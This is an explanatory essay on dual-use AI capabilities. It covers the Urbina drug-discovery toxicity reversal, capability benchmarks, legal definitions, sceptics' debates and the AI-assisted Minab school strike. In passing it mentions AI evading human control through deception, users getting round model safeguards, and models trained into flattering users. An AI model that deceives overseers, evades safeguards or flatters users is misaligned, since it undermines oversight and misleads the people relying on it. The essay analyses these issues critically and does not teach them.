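# The dual-use character of AI capabilities, and whether more capable AI means better outcomes

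## What capability, dual use and benefit mean

An AI capability is dual-use when it can be used to help or to harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them and attackers exploit them. The term comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses, and it now appears in many arguments about whether progress in AI is good for people. Those arguments tend not to distinguish between what a system can do, how much it benefits its user, and how it affects everyone else.

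The standard example comes from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues. Urbina worked for a small American company that uses machine learning to look for new medicines. The company's model proposed molecules and gave lower scores to those it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on arms control, the researchers reversed this, so that molecules predicted to be toxic scored higher. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules.

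*The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), an article in the Canadian arms-control magazine The Ploughshares Monitor, opens with 40,000 "new possible biochemical weapons", which is a fair description only with the emphasis on "possible". The researchers made none of the molecules. They were predictions, and some were probably wrong. Someone with the list would still have to work out how to make a substance, where to get the ingredients, whether the product would keep, and how to escape notice. According to the article, existing controls on chemical warfare agents would limit or prevent some of this work. The experiment did not measure the list's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a trained chemist could already do.

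It did establish the narrower point that a model must contain information about what is poisonous in order to steer away from poisons, and that this information works just as well for steering towards them. The company therefore could not have had the safety feature without the hazard.

### Capability and its measurement

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tries to get it to. A model that refuses a request may still have the capability, and a model that nobody has prompted well may be more capable than its test results suggest. Capability progress is growth over time in the range or difficulty of tasks AI systems can do. Usefulness is value to the person or organisation using the system, whatever the effect on others. Overall benefit is the net effect on everyone concerned, including people who never use the system. A model can be very good at olympiad mathematics and still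 be of no use to a florist. If a model is useful to a fraudster, that usefulness counts against its overall benefit.

Researchers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. To address this, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index.

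The method resembles the scoring of standardised exams. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. Epoch then looks for the values that best reproduce the scores models have actually achieved, on the assumption that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Many models have taken several of the same tests, and Epoch uses this overlap to estimate the difficulties rather than setting them by hand. The overlap also lets Epoch compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 through the models in between, even if those two have no test in common.

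The formula also leaves the index without a natural zero point or unit. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the gap between C and D. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes changes none of them either. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a scale, and it put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum. Because its zero point is arbitrary, a model at 165 is not ten per cent more capable than one at 150, just as a day at 22 degrees is not ten per cent hotter than a day at 20.

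Differences and trends in the index's scores are informative. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* as a record and as higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. How large an improvement a point represents depends on the measure used for comparison. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that relation held, a steady rise of 14 points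 a year would mean exponential growth in task length, by a factor of about seven each year.

The scores are also less certain than they look. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), so it is far from certain which ranks higher. Scores can shift whenever Epoch refits its statistical model, even for systems with no new results. Epoch also switched to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to the date in its *Our latest work*. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason. Less than two weeks later, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that the results depend on how much perfect scores are trimmed. They have to be trimmed to just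 below 100% because the curve in the formula never quite reaches it.

An overall score also hides differences between skills. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead in autumn 2026 with 166 overall, it scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Claude Fable 5.1, two points behind overall, beat it on software engineering with 167. Highly specialised models can score low on the index even when they are very good at their one job. The drug-discovery model of 2022 would have no score, because Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks, so anyone using the index to gauge danger would have missed it.

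Refusals also make *capability* harder to measure, because the term covers what a model could do, but testers only see what it does. Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards that blocked some requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that evaluators could either try to score the model alone or score what a customer would get, with refusals counted as failures or passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its own index. The resulting score measures the product with its safeguards, so it is a poor guide to what the underlying model could do for someone who got round them.

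Even a perfect capability score would not show how useful a model is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index. Mowshowitz, who reviews each major release, judges in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that for most household purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, which he still prefers for editing. He thinks the extra capability is real and shows on hard, long or complex tasks, which many people seldom have.

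The index doesn't measure overall benefit. Epoch calculates it from test scores, without considering who uses a model, for what, or who bears the consequences. If two countries had the same models, but the main customers were hospitals in one and extortion gangs in the other, the scores would be identical.

### Dual use, from export lists to AI

In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel (2024) traces the term "dual use" to export control rather than science. Governments wanted to sell machine tools, chemicals and electronics abroad without equipping a rival's army, so they drew up lists of goods that needed a licence. The main international list today belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries that grew out of a Cold War export-control body. The European Union's 2021 regulation covers items, including software, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes",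 and anything that can help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

That wording is precise, and Hähnel calls it the most meaningful of the four definitions he compares. But he objects that the law specifies which items count without explaining what they have in common. It also classifies items by type of user, not by harm. A ventilator has a military use in an army field hospital, but software for cheating pensioners out of their savings has none, so the definition excludes it regardless of the harm it causes.

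Life scientists needed a different definition because they worried less about shipping equipment than about publishing knowledge, and they feared terrorists as well as armies. The US National Research Council set out the problem in 2004 in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, and in 2012 the US government adopted a policy on "dual use research of concern". The phrase covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied, with serious consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. This definition includes harm to civilians, whoever causes it, but excludes remote or small-scale misuse and anything outside the life sciences. More recently, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) apply nearly the same phrase to what an AI model can do, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern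 of biological AI models*.

For AI in general, the most influential definition of "dual-use" came from President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. It applied the term to foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Under the order, a foundation model was dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), worked across a wide range of contexts, and performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

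That definition included no test for benefit. "Dual-use" had come to mean something like "dangerous, and presumably also useful". The size threshold excluded small specialist systems, so the drug-discovery model would not have qualified. The requirement of a serious national risk excluded most of the ordinary harm that people do with AI, such as fraud against individuals or an employer's surveillance of staff. The definition ceased to be policy when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

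No other major jurisdiction had settled on the same usage. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from a European think tank, compared the rules in force around mid-2024. It found that the EU's AI Act does not apply the term to AI models, and that the main multilateral export regimes did not list advanced AI explicitly. Export lists suit AI badly because they exempt software that is "generally available to the public". On a plain reading, that could exempt any open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The United States has focused instead on hardware, which officials can at least hope to trace because it is physical. Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales to China of the chips that developers use to train large models.

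The direction in which technology spreads between military and civilian use has also changed. GPS began as a military project and spread to civilians. The Ploughshares Monitor observes that most of the interesting advances in AI happen in commercial companies whose designers do not have military uses in mind, and that armed forces adapt the results. Ukraine, for example, has used computer vision to search drone footage for Russian troop movements. Arms controllers used to know roughly which laboratories to watch, but this shift makes that harder.

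Beyond the legal wording, scholars disagree about what makes something dual-use. Hähnel, building on work by Jonathan Tucker, distinguishes "determinists", who look to the object's properties, "intentionalists", who look to the user's aims, and "social contextualists", who look to the setting in which people use it. The intentionalist view is close to the neutrality thesis, the claim that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and only its uses are. Its weakness is that it makes everything dual-use, since a person can do harm even with a coffee machine. The determinist view avoids that problem but struggles with a pattern-recognition algorithm that identifies cancer cells in one setting and military targets in another. Hähnel sides with the contextualists while keeping elements of the other views, which seems right for AI. The broad sense of the term, serving both beneficial and harmful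 ends, is the one that matters for whether progress is good. But it is so easy to satisfy that calling a capability dual-use tells us little until we also know how much harm it makes possible, how easily, and for whom.

### Kinds of harm, and why general-purpose models are a special case

Dual use concerns what people can do with a system that works. Much of the harm from AI does not come from bad intentions, and it helps to distinguish this harm from deliberate misuse.

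Misuse is the deliberate use of a working system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a model write messages that pass for a bank's. Failure harm happens because a system works less well than its users believe. For example, a shop owner asks a chatbot for a tax deadline, gets a confident wrong date and pays a fine. Side effects harm third parties even though the system works and the user means no harm. A navigation app that routes drivers around a traffic jam may get them home sooner but bring noise and fumes to people living on a quiet street.

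A more capable chatbot would probably have given the right tax deadline. A more capable model would also have written a more convincing fake bank message, and a better navigation app might have found the quiet street sooner. Some cases seem to fit more than one category. If a company's filter lets the fraudster's request through, the filter has failed, but the victim loses money because the model wrote well, so the harm still counts as misuse.

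Among older technologies, only some goods were dual-use, and an official could often write a specification that separated a sensitive valve or machine tool from an ordinary one. General-purpose models can't be separated this way, because their developers train them in skills such as reading code, planning and explaining chemistry, which serve nearly every purpose. The Centre for Future Generations points out that dual-use rules work by identifying specific uses, which is difficult for general-purpose AI because even the developers have trouble finding out everything a model can do.

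The effort needed to switch purposes has fallen too. In 2022, repurposing a drug-discovery tool for a harmful purpose took specialists who had access to the company's model and knew how to alter it. The user of a general-purpose model only has to type a different request. Safeguards against misuse have to be added separately from the skill, by training the model to refuse, using filters, or setting rules about who gets access.

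Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Under the 2023 order's definition, a model remained dual-use even if its developer supplied it with safeguards like Fable's, meant to keep users away from the dangerous capabilities.

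## Why "Is AI improving?" and "Is AI good?" are separate questions

A capability index can show, within its margins of error, that AI is improving. Whether AI is good for people depends on its overall benefit, which takes in everyone it affects. Put that way, the two questions are hard to confuse, but in argument people often slide from one to the other, usually by one of four inferences:

1. AI is capable, so it is good.
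2. AI is harmful, so it is useless.
3. AI is useless, so it is harmless.
4. AI is capable, so it is harmful on balance.

A single case with a true premise and a false conclusion refutes an inference as a general rule, and all four inferences have such cases. A refuted rule can still describe a tendency, so the counterexamples don't show how often capable systems turn out well or badly.

### Four counterexamples

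*AI can be bad without being useless* (Masley, 2025) recounts an exchange on the forum Hacker News. Masley had written that the world would be better without TikTok, that it would still be silly to call TikTok useless to its users, and that he felt the same about chatbots. A reader asked how he could believe both things without a very unusual definition of "useful". Masley replied that nuclear weapons, guns, alcohol and TikTok all give some people something they want, and that he would still like to see less of them.

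The items on the list differ in whom they harm. A nuclear weapon is useful to the country that has it largely because it threatens other countries, while much of the harm from alcohol falls on the drinkers. So something can be useful without being beneficial overall, either because users ignore the harm to others or because they misjudge the harm to themselves.

Masley thinks a reasonable person could accept a case against chatbots that is mostly about their effects on users. On this view, people trust chatbots for facts, end up with more false information than older sources would have given them, and skip thinking they needed to do for themselves. Masley does not endorse this case. He uses chatbots for tasks like sorting lists and rough calculations, and he checks the sources when he asks about something contentious. But he thinks a critic can consistently accept that he gets value from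 chatbots and still believe they are bad overall.

That case doesn't show that a system can do its task well and still do harm, though, because part of it rests on chatbots getting facts wrong. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a better example, an American raid in Syria in October 2019. Special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into warfare, detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the men would have been safer with a worse detector, even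 though the software did what its designers wanted, which was to find vehicles and not to identify the people in them.

AI can be harmful without being useless, and many harms depend on a tool being useful to someone. A fraudster, for example, needs a forged voice to be convincing. One reader who replied to Masley thought that people who hate AI, mostly over its effects on art, want it to be "bad" in the sense of useless as well as bad for society. Another partly blamed the industry, whose executives seldom say their products do a few things well and instead promise to change everything. People who hear that promise may well think that calling AI useful means accepting the whole promise.

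Theranos, an American blood-testing company, is an example of how useless things can be harmful. It sold the public medical tests run on machines that did not work. The danger came from patients and doctors acting on the results.

Casey Newton's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, 2024) collects cases that count against the claim that capable AI must do more harm than good. They include software that detects tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice and a system that restored the voice of a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. The tuberculosis example is the stronger of the two because it is hard to see what a criminal would do with a better test for the disease. Reproducing a voice is dual-use, even if this use was kind, because telephone fraudsters want to do it too.

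### The quarrel over AI scepticism

Newton's essay is mainly an argument about AI's critics. After a conference in Berkeley in late 2024, he divided them into two camps. One, mostly outside the industry, held that AI "is fake and sucks". The other, many of whose members worked at AI companies or studied the technology closely, held that it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp.

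He argued that AI was real by citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure, and the range of things people were already doing with AI. His evidence that it was dangerous came from Amazon's chief security officer, who said that over six or seven months, attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or involved AI.

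Newton associated the "fake and sucks" view with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, while granting that Marcus does not quite hold it. Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, objecting that the two camps are a false choice, since a stupid AI can be dangerous. A system with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda, and a military might choose targets with a system known to make things up. Marcus believes that AI is real, that large language models are wildly overrated, and that they are already dangerous despite their limits. He also thinks governments should prepare for much more powerful AI even if there is only a 5 per cent chance that he is wrong about its pace.

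Benjamin Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, published a week after Newton's essay, sorts the sceptics into eight groups, with Marcus in a category of his own, and asks whether each group believes AI is fake or that it sucks. For seven groups, Riley's answer is no. Cognitive scientists who doubt that language models can reason still find them interesting. Teachers worry about students handing over their thinking, which would not be a worry if the tools did nothing. Only a "neo-Luddite wing" of journalists and bloggers comes close to Newton's description, and even there Riley's answer is "kind of". The classification is Riley's impression of a movement he belongs to, not a survey, but it is enough to show that Newton mistook one group's opinion for everyone's.

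Some of the claims about capability in this dispute are now out of date. Marcus wrote that he would bet a lot on the returns from language models diminishing "now or very soon", and that he had often speculated about a five-year slowdown. The slowdown did not come, and as the previous section described, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen faster since September 2024 than it did among models without reasoning training. Marcus also maintained that none of the old weaknesses, including mathematical reasoning, had been "remotely robustly solved". That claim no longer holds for mathematics, because AI systems now prove conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle, with a computer checking every step.

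His narrower claim, that more data and computing power alone would not be enough, has held up better. He told Newton that if generative AI did improve, it would probably be because developers added something else, and training models to reason at length arguably qualifies. Both men also agreed that nobody could guarantee that a given system would be honest or harmless, which is still true.

Marcus could be completely wrong about capability and still be right about harm, because the discrimination, deepfakes and propaganda on his list can occur whether or not AI keeps improving. Newton similarly thought the systems of 2024 were more honest and helpful than those of 2022 but were also causing more harm.

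### Harm from technology that works and technology that doesn't

In a 2023 essay, David Karpf, who writes about the history of predictions about technology, distinguishes two "failure modes" of a new technology. It may work as advertised and cause trouble because many people use it, or work less well than advertised and cause trouble because people rely on it anyway.

Karpf's example of trouble from a working product is the AirTag, Apple's small tracker for lost keys. It finds keys well, but once it was cheap, men also began slipping it into women's bags to follow them, and Apple had to add warnings for people carrying someone else's tracker. For products that don't work well enough, he cites Theranos and the automated welfare systems that Virginia Eubanks studied in *Automating Inequality* (2018). American state agencies adopted these systems to improve services and lower costs. According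 to Karpf, the data and the conclusions drawn from them were bad, and the public could see neither. In this report's terms, the AirTag case is misuse and the welfare case is failure harm.

Karpf had a student who wanted to write a paper on Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and businesses. The student thought Palantir was evil because it helped drones find targets and helped the police harass people. He also thought its software was poor. The two complaints together reminded Karpf of the old joke about a diner who complains that the food is inedible and the portions are too small. Karpf spent the semester pressing the student to decide whether Palantir was harmful because its products worked, or because they didn't and gave the institutions using them a false air of mathematical certainty.

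The joke is a little unfair to the student, because software can be good at finding people and bad at telling which of them are dangerous, which would make both complaints true. But Karpf is right that they call for different remedies. Better data and independent audits would address the complaint about errors. They would not address the objection that the strikes themselves are wrong, and they might make things worse by making the strikes easier to defend. Karpf imagines Palantir replying that if the United States is going to carry out drone strikes, they had better be precise.

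For systems that help to choose targets, Karpf sets a minimum moral threshold: the new system must make fewer errors than the one it replaces. That leaves open whether to count errors per strike or errors in total. The number of wrongful strikes is

wrongful strikes = strikes × error rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army used to carry out 1,000 strikes in a campaign and got 2 per cent of them wrong, or 20. New software halves the error rate to 1 per cent but lets the same staff prepare 5,000 strikes, so the army now carries out 50 wrongful strikes. A manufacturer could accurately cite the lower error rate to defend the software, while a human rights group could accurately cite the higher number of wrongful strikes to condemn it.

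Karpf thought in 2023 that people were paying too much attention to AI that works and too little to AI that doesn't. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* (2025), Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer say they think critics have since made too much of the gap between promise and performance. They define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't, so exposing hype corrects a technical claim. They argue that this often misses the point, because a tool that fails at its official task may succeed at another that matters more to the buyer.

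One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media posts and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with the government's foreign policy. The system will produce false positives. But if the aims are to deport more people and to frighten the rest into silence, they argue, accuracy hardly matters. Each false positive is another cancelled visa, and people who can't predict whom the system will flag will feel they could be next.

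This is convincing up to a point, but the system must be somewhat accurate. Someone deciding whether to post an opinion has reason to keep quiet only if posting raises the chance of punishment. If the system flagged people entirely at random, silence would offer no protection. A system intimidates people when it flags its intended targets more often than chance but the boundary of what it flags is unclear, so people stay well away from it. A very bad system could still intimidate people for a while if they believed it was better than it was. How much surveillance actually changes what people say and do has to be measured, which a later section discusses.

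Blix and Glimmer also use wages as an example. Employers don't have to believe that AI can do a job as well as a person. If it does the job somewhat worse but much more cheaply, some customers will accept the trade, as they do with flat-pack furniture. Here too, the tool must be good enough that somebody will pay for its output. Once a substitute is available, the worker's bargaining position weakens, even if the employer never uses it. The harm comes from an economic arrangement rather than a technical fault, a distinction the security writer Bruce Schneier also draws. Blix and Glimmer describe this mechanism but don't measure it, and they say only that wages will "likely" fall.

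The systems in both examples do their advertised job badly but are still useful to a government or an employer, at other people's expense. Calling a system "useless" therefore doesn't establish that it is harmless, because it may still be useful for another purpose or to someone else.

### Can critics call AI both useless and harmful?

Those details also help address a common charge against AI's fiercest critics. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna argue that the AI industry sells a product that does not do what it promises, and they document the damage they think it does. Francesco D'Isa, writing in The Philosophical Salon in 2026, replies that they can't consistently make both claims.

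D'Isa quotes the book's statement that what companies are developing as AI "does not work" and does not help the great majority of people alive. He compares this with its account of the harm AI does: translators, illustrators and authors losing work, film studios using image generators in place of concept artists, and the magazine Clarkesworld suspending submissions because machine-written stories had swamped it. If the output were really garbage, he argues, nobody would want it, and nobody would lose a job to it. He praises the book's chapters on labour and public services, and allows that some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but he thinks the claim that AI does not work and the claim that it does this harm need incompatible premises.

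Producing convincing text and being right are different tasks, so a language model can be good at the first and bad at the second. Its errors are then more dangerous because they are convincing. In the encyclopaedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) explains that language models produce plausible-looking text in many fields and that readers instinctively imagine a mind behind it, which she calls a parlour trick. Companies can then sell the systems as nearly finished solutions to problems they don't reliably solve. She cites a review of documented failures by Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022), which found that most discussion of AI, including proposals to regulate it, assumes without good evidence that the systems work as claimed.

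The Clarkesworld case fits this reply well. A machine-written story takes up an editor's time when it is just good enough that someone must read a page before rejecting it. The magazine would therefore be harmed even if it never accepted one.

The translators are a harder case, because a client did accept the machine's work. Bender reports that translators have lost commissions and been offered work correcting machine translations instead, with pay reduced by more than the effort. The machine is useful to the agency, which pays less, while the translator bears part of the cost of its mistakes. The output may be unreliable, but it can't be worthless, since correcting it must cost the agency less than commissioning a translation from scratch.

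D'Isa argues that either users can't tell good AI output from bad, in which case the real problem is human credulity, or some of them can, in which case the tools are useful to those people and the claim that they don't work is wrong. He overlooks buyers who can tell the difference but don't mind because someone else has to live with the result. A hospital manager might know that an automated service gives worse advice than a nurse and buy it anyway to save money.

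The charge of contradiction does not apply to the careful version of the critics' view, in which AI is unreliable at tasks that matter and harmful partly for that reason, but it does apply to the sweeping version. According to D'Isa, Bender told an audience in November 2024 that language models are right only by luck and no more worth asking than a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A source of random answers would not score higher on tests every year, and so many people would not keep using it. D'Isa cites a 2025 report by the security company UpGuard in which more than 80 per cent of workers said they used AI tools their employer had not authorised, about half of them regularly. The survey does not show that the tools improved their work, but people seldom break a rule at work to use something that is no use to them.

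Critics also have a practical reason to drop the sweeping claim that AI doesn't work. An argument based on that claim weakens each time a model improves, even if the harm has stayed the same or grown.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), though other counts differ somewhat. The mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

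American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the software combines radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes how to strike and with which weapons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with its help, the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. So Karpf's question to his student, whether the harm came from AI that worked or AI that didn't, now applies to an actual strike.

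The press reports agree most closely about the data. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. By the time of the strike, it had its own walls and entrances and a playground, all visible from space. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation that traced the data error to 2019. An analyst noticed the changes that year and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the record.

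Accounts of the AI's role differ. Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who thought the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades. By this account, AI was more likely to have prevented the error than caused it, because comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, would have revealed the school.

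Bloomberg's later investigation, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, attributed a larger role to the software. According to EconoTimes's summary, Maven used the outdated record and recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command trusted these recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars, and specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

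In a March interview that Democracy Now! rebroadcast, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, presented the campaign as a first for this kind of technology. Even if software sets the pace of a campaign without causing a particular mistake, a faster pace leaves less time to catch mistakes from other sources. A company that takes credit for the speed therefore shares responsibility for the consequences.

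Whether Maven "worked" depends on what counts as part of the system. The software apparently processed the record it had, and former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed. If the system includes the database, the people reviewing the targets and the time they had, it failed badly. If Bloomberg's sources are right that staff took a recommendation as a sign that the target was sound, then the staff believed the system worked better than it did, and Minab was failure harm even if the code had no fault. Someone who thinks the United States should not have been bombing Iran at all has a different complaint, the student's other one, which a perfect database would not resolve.

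The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the public knows of them only through unnamed officials. It is unclear whether commanders ran an optional check on the intelligence behind the target. Sources also disagree about the part played by Anthropic's Claude, which ran inside Maven at the time. The Decoder credits it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. Most importantly, nobody has shown that a slower process would have spared the school. People had years to correct the record and did not, which counts against blaming speed alone.

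Karpf's threshold can't be applied either, because no one has published error rates for Maven or for the procedures it replaced. The closest thing to a test comes from an earlier war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at the first uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the software was introduced, which doesn't show that the software caused the rise but does count against the assumption that better detection makes war safer for civilians.

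Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths have often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The ability to compare satellite images could have helped people question the targets already on the list as well as add new ones.

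### How capability still bears on benefit

Although neither question answers the other, a change in capability usually changes the harm as well, sometimes in both directions at once. For failure harm, the main quantities are how often people use a system, how often it errs, how many of its errors nobody catches, and how much damage an uncaught error does:

failure harm = uses × error rate × share of errors uncaught × damage per uncaught error.

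Greater capability normally lowers the error rate, but it can also lead people to check less, ask more questions, and rely on AI for more important ones. For example, a chatbot might get 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and its users, knowing this, might check carefully and catch 8 of those errors, leaving two. A later version gets only 2 in 100 wrong, but its users have stopped checking and catch almost none, so nearly two errors still get through. If people now ask it three times as many questions, or trust it with more important ones, errors do more harm in total even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was. If users keep checking as carefully as before, they get most of the benefit of the improvement.

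Misuse has no such offset, because a fraudster gains from a better model and has every reason to keep checking its output. More capable models also enable misuse that weaker models could not.

Whether greater accuracy does more good than harm therefore depends on whether the harm came from the software's errors or from its intended use. If a welfare office's software wrongly cuts off people's payments, a more accurate system could be a great improvement. Greater accuracy mostly helps the government when it uses software to find its critics. Both effects can occur together in a targeting system. Software that reliably noticed a playground could have kept the school in Minab off the target list, but software that was better at reading images would also find more things to strike.

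## Whether AI only amplifies its users' aims

One response to a case like Minab is that the software hardly matters, because people decide what to do with it. Persily (2024) generalizes this view in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, writing that AI "amplifies the abilities of all good and bad actors" to reach the goals they have always had. Persily, who teaches law at Stanford, takes his examples from elections. Foreign intelligence officers meddling in another country's vote once needed staff who wrote its language well, but AI now lets them produce targeted disinformation in that language cheaply. A candidate with little money can compete with a rich incumbent by using AI to create advertisements, a jingle and a team of automated "volunteers" that talk to voters.

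The maxim is close to the neutrality thesis, which can seem to settle whether progress in AI is good:

1. A capability has no aims of its own.
2. What makes an outcome good or bad is the aim of the person using the capability.
3. More capability helps all users in the same proportion.
4. So progress in capability leaves the balance of good and harm unchanged.

Persily writes only that AI helps everyone, not that it helps everyone equally. But each step of the argument sounds reasonable by itself, and anyone who accepts them all seems to have no reason to want AI to improve faster or slower.

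### Where the values are

Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reports that philosophers of technology widely reject the neutrality thesis, although it remains a platitude among the public and people who build technology. The thesis's most explicit defender is Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech. In *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), Pitt responds to the claim in a book that the contraceptive pill had a "built-in normativity", because it gave women control over when to have children and so changed the balance of power between women and men. Pitt says a Catholic researcher developed the pill to regularise the cycles of women struggling to conceive, so that they could have more children. If the pill contained its maker's values, they would be the opposite of those the book attributed to it. Pitt concludes that the values belong to people and show in their decisions. To understand the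 pill morally, he suggests asking a woman why she chose it, or the manufacturer why it picked those materials.

Pitt later added, in an argument Miller reconstructs, that if objects contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them there, and that they can't. In the plans of an overpass, a critic can only point to a number for its height, which looks much like the number for the depth of the roadbed. Miller replies that designers often succeed because nobody notices what an object is for. Many city benches, for example, have high bars between the seats that stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about them. Under Miller's proposed test, an object embodies a value if it needs certain features to perform a value-laden function and those features have no other reasonable justification.

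Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's replies unconvincing but rejects the neutrality thesis. He argues that Pitt looks for values in an object described purely as matter, such as a heap of stone with certain dimensions. Calling that heap an overpass already involves saying what it is for. Researchers can identify functions by observation, and Heyndels thinks they can identify some moral values the same way.

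Built-in aims are easier to look for in an AI model than in a simple tool. A bare skill may have no aims, just as knowing how a virus spreads is different from wanting to spread one. But people send their requests to a model whose developer has trained its behavior as well as its skills. Heyndels reports a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky, that a hammer doesn't care whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull. A chatbot differs from a hammer in this respect if it will write a bank's newsletter but won't write a message impersonating the bank. Evaluators can test this by sending it both requests a thousand times and counting the refusals. Training can also leave a model with tendencies that its developer did not intend, such as flattering its users.

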